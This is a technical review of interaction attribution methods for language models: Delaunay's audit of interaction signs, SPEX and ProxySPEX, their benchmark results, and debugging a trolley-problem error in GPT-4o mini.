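Delaunay tested whether the index could recover the logic of his planted rules. Exact values for every pair of words in a note would take 2ᴹ calls, so he kept only the five words with the highest attributions and scored all 32 combinations of them. He counted a rule as recovered if the index showed which of the five words belonged to it and gave the correct sign for their interaction. The table shows the share of rules recovered across six decision models.

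| Rule | Index on probabilities | Index on log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two code words | 0.877 | 0.975 |
| Any of three code words | 0.825 | 0.963 |
| Both of two code words | 1.000 | 0.911 |

Log-odds worked better for redundant words, and probabilities worked better for words that the model needed together. All three differences were statistically significant, though each row is based on only 9 to 24 different notes.

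For two redundant words, the sign was correct 98.8% of the time on both scales. The difference between the scales came from identifying the right pair. When a model is nearly certain, ordinary words that support the same answer also look redundant on the probability scale, so the code words don't stand out. Using log-odds removes this effect, which also appeared in the example with log-odds starting at 0. For rules that need both words, many of the 32 texts have probabilities near zero, where log-odds are noisy.

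The advantage of log-odds didn't carry over to Qwen3.5-4B, the general-purpose model, even though its probabilities were just as close to 1. Delaunay suggests that the advantage depends on how decision models produce their answers, but one comparison model is weak evidence for that.

The audit also includes a Leave-One-Out version of the pairwise score, which presumably removes the two words from an otherwise complete text. On the probability scale, it recovered 79% of the rules with two redundant words but only 20% of those with three. The drop is expected because, if any one of three words is enough, removing two changes nothing, and the difference is zero for every pair.

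### A test with four model calls

Once someone suspects a particular pair, the sign takes only four calls: the empty text, each word alone and both words together. Delaunay ran this test on the true pairs of code words, and it gave the correct sign in 98% to 100% of cases. (The formula printed in his paper leaves out one of the two single-word terms, but the calculation needs both.)

He proposes using the test to choose between probabilities and log-odds before computing the full index. This seems less useful than it sounds, because the test needs a candidate pair, and the sign of the result already gives the answer for that pair. When the pair is unknown, one could test all ten pairs of the five words, which takes 16 different texts, half as many as the full index.

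The test looks at two words in an otherwise empty text, so it misses rules that need three words. No pair of those words does anything alone, and every difference is zero. Removing the pair from the full text would detect such a rule. After a Leave-One-Out run, which has already scored the full text and each single removal, this version takes one more call per pair. But as the 20% result suggests, it misses rules in which any one of three words is enough. Running both versions detects both kinds of rule.

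### Whether interaction signs help someone predict the model

An explanation should help people predict what a model will do on inputs they haven't seen. Delaunay tested this with other models in place of people. Four simulator models predicted the decisions of Tev1-0.8B on 55 notes with planted code words. The simulators saw each note and a summary of an explanation, but not the rule. In 30 of the notes, some of the rule's code words were missing.

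| Simulator | No explanation | KernelSHAP on log-odds | With interaction signs added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-31B | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.982 |
| Nimble-9B | 0.745 | 0.800 | 0.964 |
| Gemma4-8B | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.836 |
| Tev1-4B | 0.800 | 0.818 | 0.800 |

For Gemma4-31B, the improvement amounts to ten more correct predictions, on the ten notes that contained just one of two words the rule required together. Without the signs, it got all ten wrong, apparently because it treated one code word as enough. Attributions to single words had not helped it at all.

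The signs did not help Tev1-4B and barely helped Gemma4-8B. Some readers evidently cannot use them, and the experiment doesn't show whether people can. The experiment also covers only one explained model and a set of artificial rules in which interactions decide everything. The signs would probably matter less on ordinary text, where most words contribute a little.

### Searching for interactions with SPEX

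Five words have ten pairs, but a text of 100 words has 4,950 pairs and about 79 million combinations of up to five words. SPEX, the method that Kang and colleagues compared with the additive methods, looks for the important combinations without listing every combination.

The SPEX paper's opening example is the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Additive methods give positive attributions to both "never" and "fails", which might suggest that the model takes "fails" as praise. SPEX reports the double negative "never fails" as a combination.

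SPEX writes the value function as a sum of terms, one for each set of features. A term contributes its coefficient with a plus sign if the mask keeps an even number of the features in its set, and with a minus sign if it keeps an odd number. This is a Fourier transform for masks. For the three-group example, the coefficients are:

| Set | Either finding is enough | The model needs both |
|---|---|---|
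| Empty set | 0.675 | 0.325 |
| A | −0.175 | −0.175 |
| B | −0.175 | −0.175 |
| C | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| A and B | −0.175 | +0.175 |

The other three coefficients are zero. Apart from the constant, the two rules differ only in the sign of the pair's term. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) lists the formulas that turn these coefficients into other measures. The Shapley value formula uses only sets with an odd number of features, so the pair's term drops out and KernelSHAP gives the same answer for both rules. Multiplying the pair's term by 4 gives the interaction index, which is −0.7 or +0.7 depending on the rule.

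To find the large coefficients, SPEX assumes that there are few of them and proceeds in three stages:

1. It scores a specially designed set of 256 masks. A quick calculation on the results gives 256 totals, each the sum of a random share of the coefficients. If few coefficients are large, many totals contain only one.
2. It repeats the set with some features switched, so that masks which kept them now remove them and vice versa. A large coefficient changes sign if its set contains an odd number of the switched features. The pattern of sign changes identifies the set.
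3. It subtracts each coefficient it has found from the other totals, which can leave another one on its own, and continues until it finds no more.

Switching one feature at a time would take 1,000 repeats for 1,000 features. SPEX uses an error-correcting code, a technique for recovering messages from noisy transmissions, to choose which features to switch, and needs only 56 repeats. It uses three independent sets of masks, for a total of 43,008 model calls.

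The table compares SPEX's average R² in Kang and colleagues' benchmark of new random masks with that of the best additive method.

| Input | Best additive method | SPEX | Terms SPEX used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 8–15 words | 0.84 | 1.00 | 370 |
| Reviews, 64–127 words | 0.66 | 0.87 | 118 |
| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.59 | 0.71 | 82 |
| DROP, 128–255 words | 0.43 | 0.67 | 59 |
| DROP, 256–511 words | 0.44 | 0.48 | 57 |
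| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 0.38 | 0.87 | 108 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.53 | 0.63 | 73 |

The improvement is largest for short HotpotQA contexts, where answering requires combining facts from several sentences. It is much smaller for the longest texts and close to zero for one group of DROP questions.

With a few dozen features, a simpler regression with a term for every pair of features, similar to PolySHAP, does about as well as SPEX. It scored 0.90 on reviews of 32 to 63 words, compared with 0.93 for SPEX, and 0.59 on HotpotQA contexts of 32 to 63 sentences, compared with 0.57. SPEX is most useful with more features than this, when including a term for every pair becomes impractical.

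### Debugging a wrong answer

Kang and colleagues also explained a mistake by GPT-4o mini. They changed the trolley problem, an ethical puzzle, so that the trolley was heading away from the five people on the track. This left no reason to pull the lever, but the model gave the wrong answer 92.1% of the time.

SHAP gave the two mentions of "trolley" the most negative attributions. SPEX found a negative interaction between both mentions and the words "pulling" and "lever". Kang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model was reacting to the familiar wording of the original puzzle. This is plausible, but one interaction in one prompt cannot confirm it.

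For a small Llama model with the same problem, many words in the last sentence, which mentions that pulling the lever may cause strain, had negative effects. Removing that sentence tests the explanation directly, and doing so raised the model's accuracy from 11.8% to 20.8%, even though the sentence gives a reason for the correct answer.

### Fewer calls with ProxySPEX

Butler and colleagues estimate that SPEX takes about 20,000 calls for 100 features. Their method, ProxySPEX, reaches the same R² with roughly a tenth as many.

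It relies on a pattern they found in two models, one for sentiment and one for matching images with captions. If an interaction had one of the largest coefficients, the smaller interactions within it usually did too, such as the pairs within a set of three features. On average, more than 80% of the sets formed by dropping one feature from a top interaction were also among the top ones.

Boosted decision trees suit this pattern because they build up combinations one feature at a time. A tree first splits on a feature that matters by itself, then on one that matters given the first. ProxySPEX scores random masks, trains the trees to predict the scores, and calculates the trees' Fourier coefficients exactly. It then keeps only the largest coefficients, and about 200 were enough in its tests. A final regression can refine them.

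Butler and colleagues compared ProxySPEX with a lasso on four datasets. They used between two and eight times n × log₂(n) masks for n features, which is about 1,300 to 5,300 masks for 100 features. ProxySPEX's R² was about 15% to 25% higher than the lasso's on average. The lasso soon stopped improving as they added masks, because its additive formula cannot represent interactions, however much data is used to fit it. With so few masks, SPEX often did worse than the lasso.

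Total time fell by a smaller factor than the number of calls, because training the trees also takes time. It fell by a factor of about three for the small sentiment model and five for the larger image model. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) describes a later variant, ProxySHAP, that speeds up the last stage by calculating the interaction index directly from the trees.

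### The price of including interactions

Even ProxySPEX needs more model calls than many attributions do. ContextCite, for example, could work with 32 masks when only a few sentences mattered. SPEX at its main settings can take more calls than scoring every possible mask. It uses 21,504 calls for a text with 14 features, which has only 16,384 possible masks.

Both methods also depend on how the interactions are structured. SPEX needs few of the coefficients to be large. If 100 are large, about two thirds of them will each be the only large one in one of SPEX's 256 totals. If 1,000 are large, only about 2% will be, which leaves SPEX very few to start from. ProxySPEX needs the smaller interactions within a large one to matter too. In a simulation where sets of five features mattered but none of their subsets did, the boosted trees performed poorly, because no split improved the fit on its own.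 A low R² on new masks would reveal either failure.

Making the result easier to read is a harder problem. A list of 82 terms, some of them combinations of four or five words, takes far longer to understand than a few highlighted words. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (Sanchez and Yu, 2026) grades SPEX, which Yu helped create, on five kinds of evidence. SPEX received partial credit on three and none on the other two, which were whether different readers would understand the output in the same way and whether it had led to an action that worked. Sanchez and Yu note that researchers still find complex combinations of words difficult to interpret. SPEX recovered the sentences that people had marked in HotpotQA better than other interaction methods did, but the marks only listed sentences, so they could not confirm that the model combined them as SPEX reported.

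Looking only at pairs among the top five words keeps the list short but can leave out words that explain the prediction. In the example with "ruled out yesterday", "chest pain" gets a Shapley value of +0.35 and the phrase that cancels it gets −0.35. A ranking from most positive to most negative puts that phrase last, so an analyst should choose candidates by the absolute value of their attributions.
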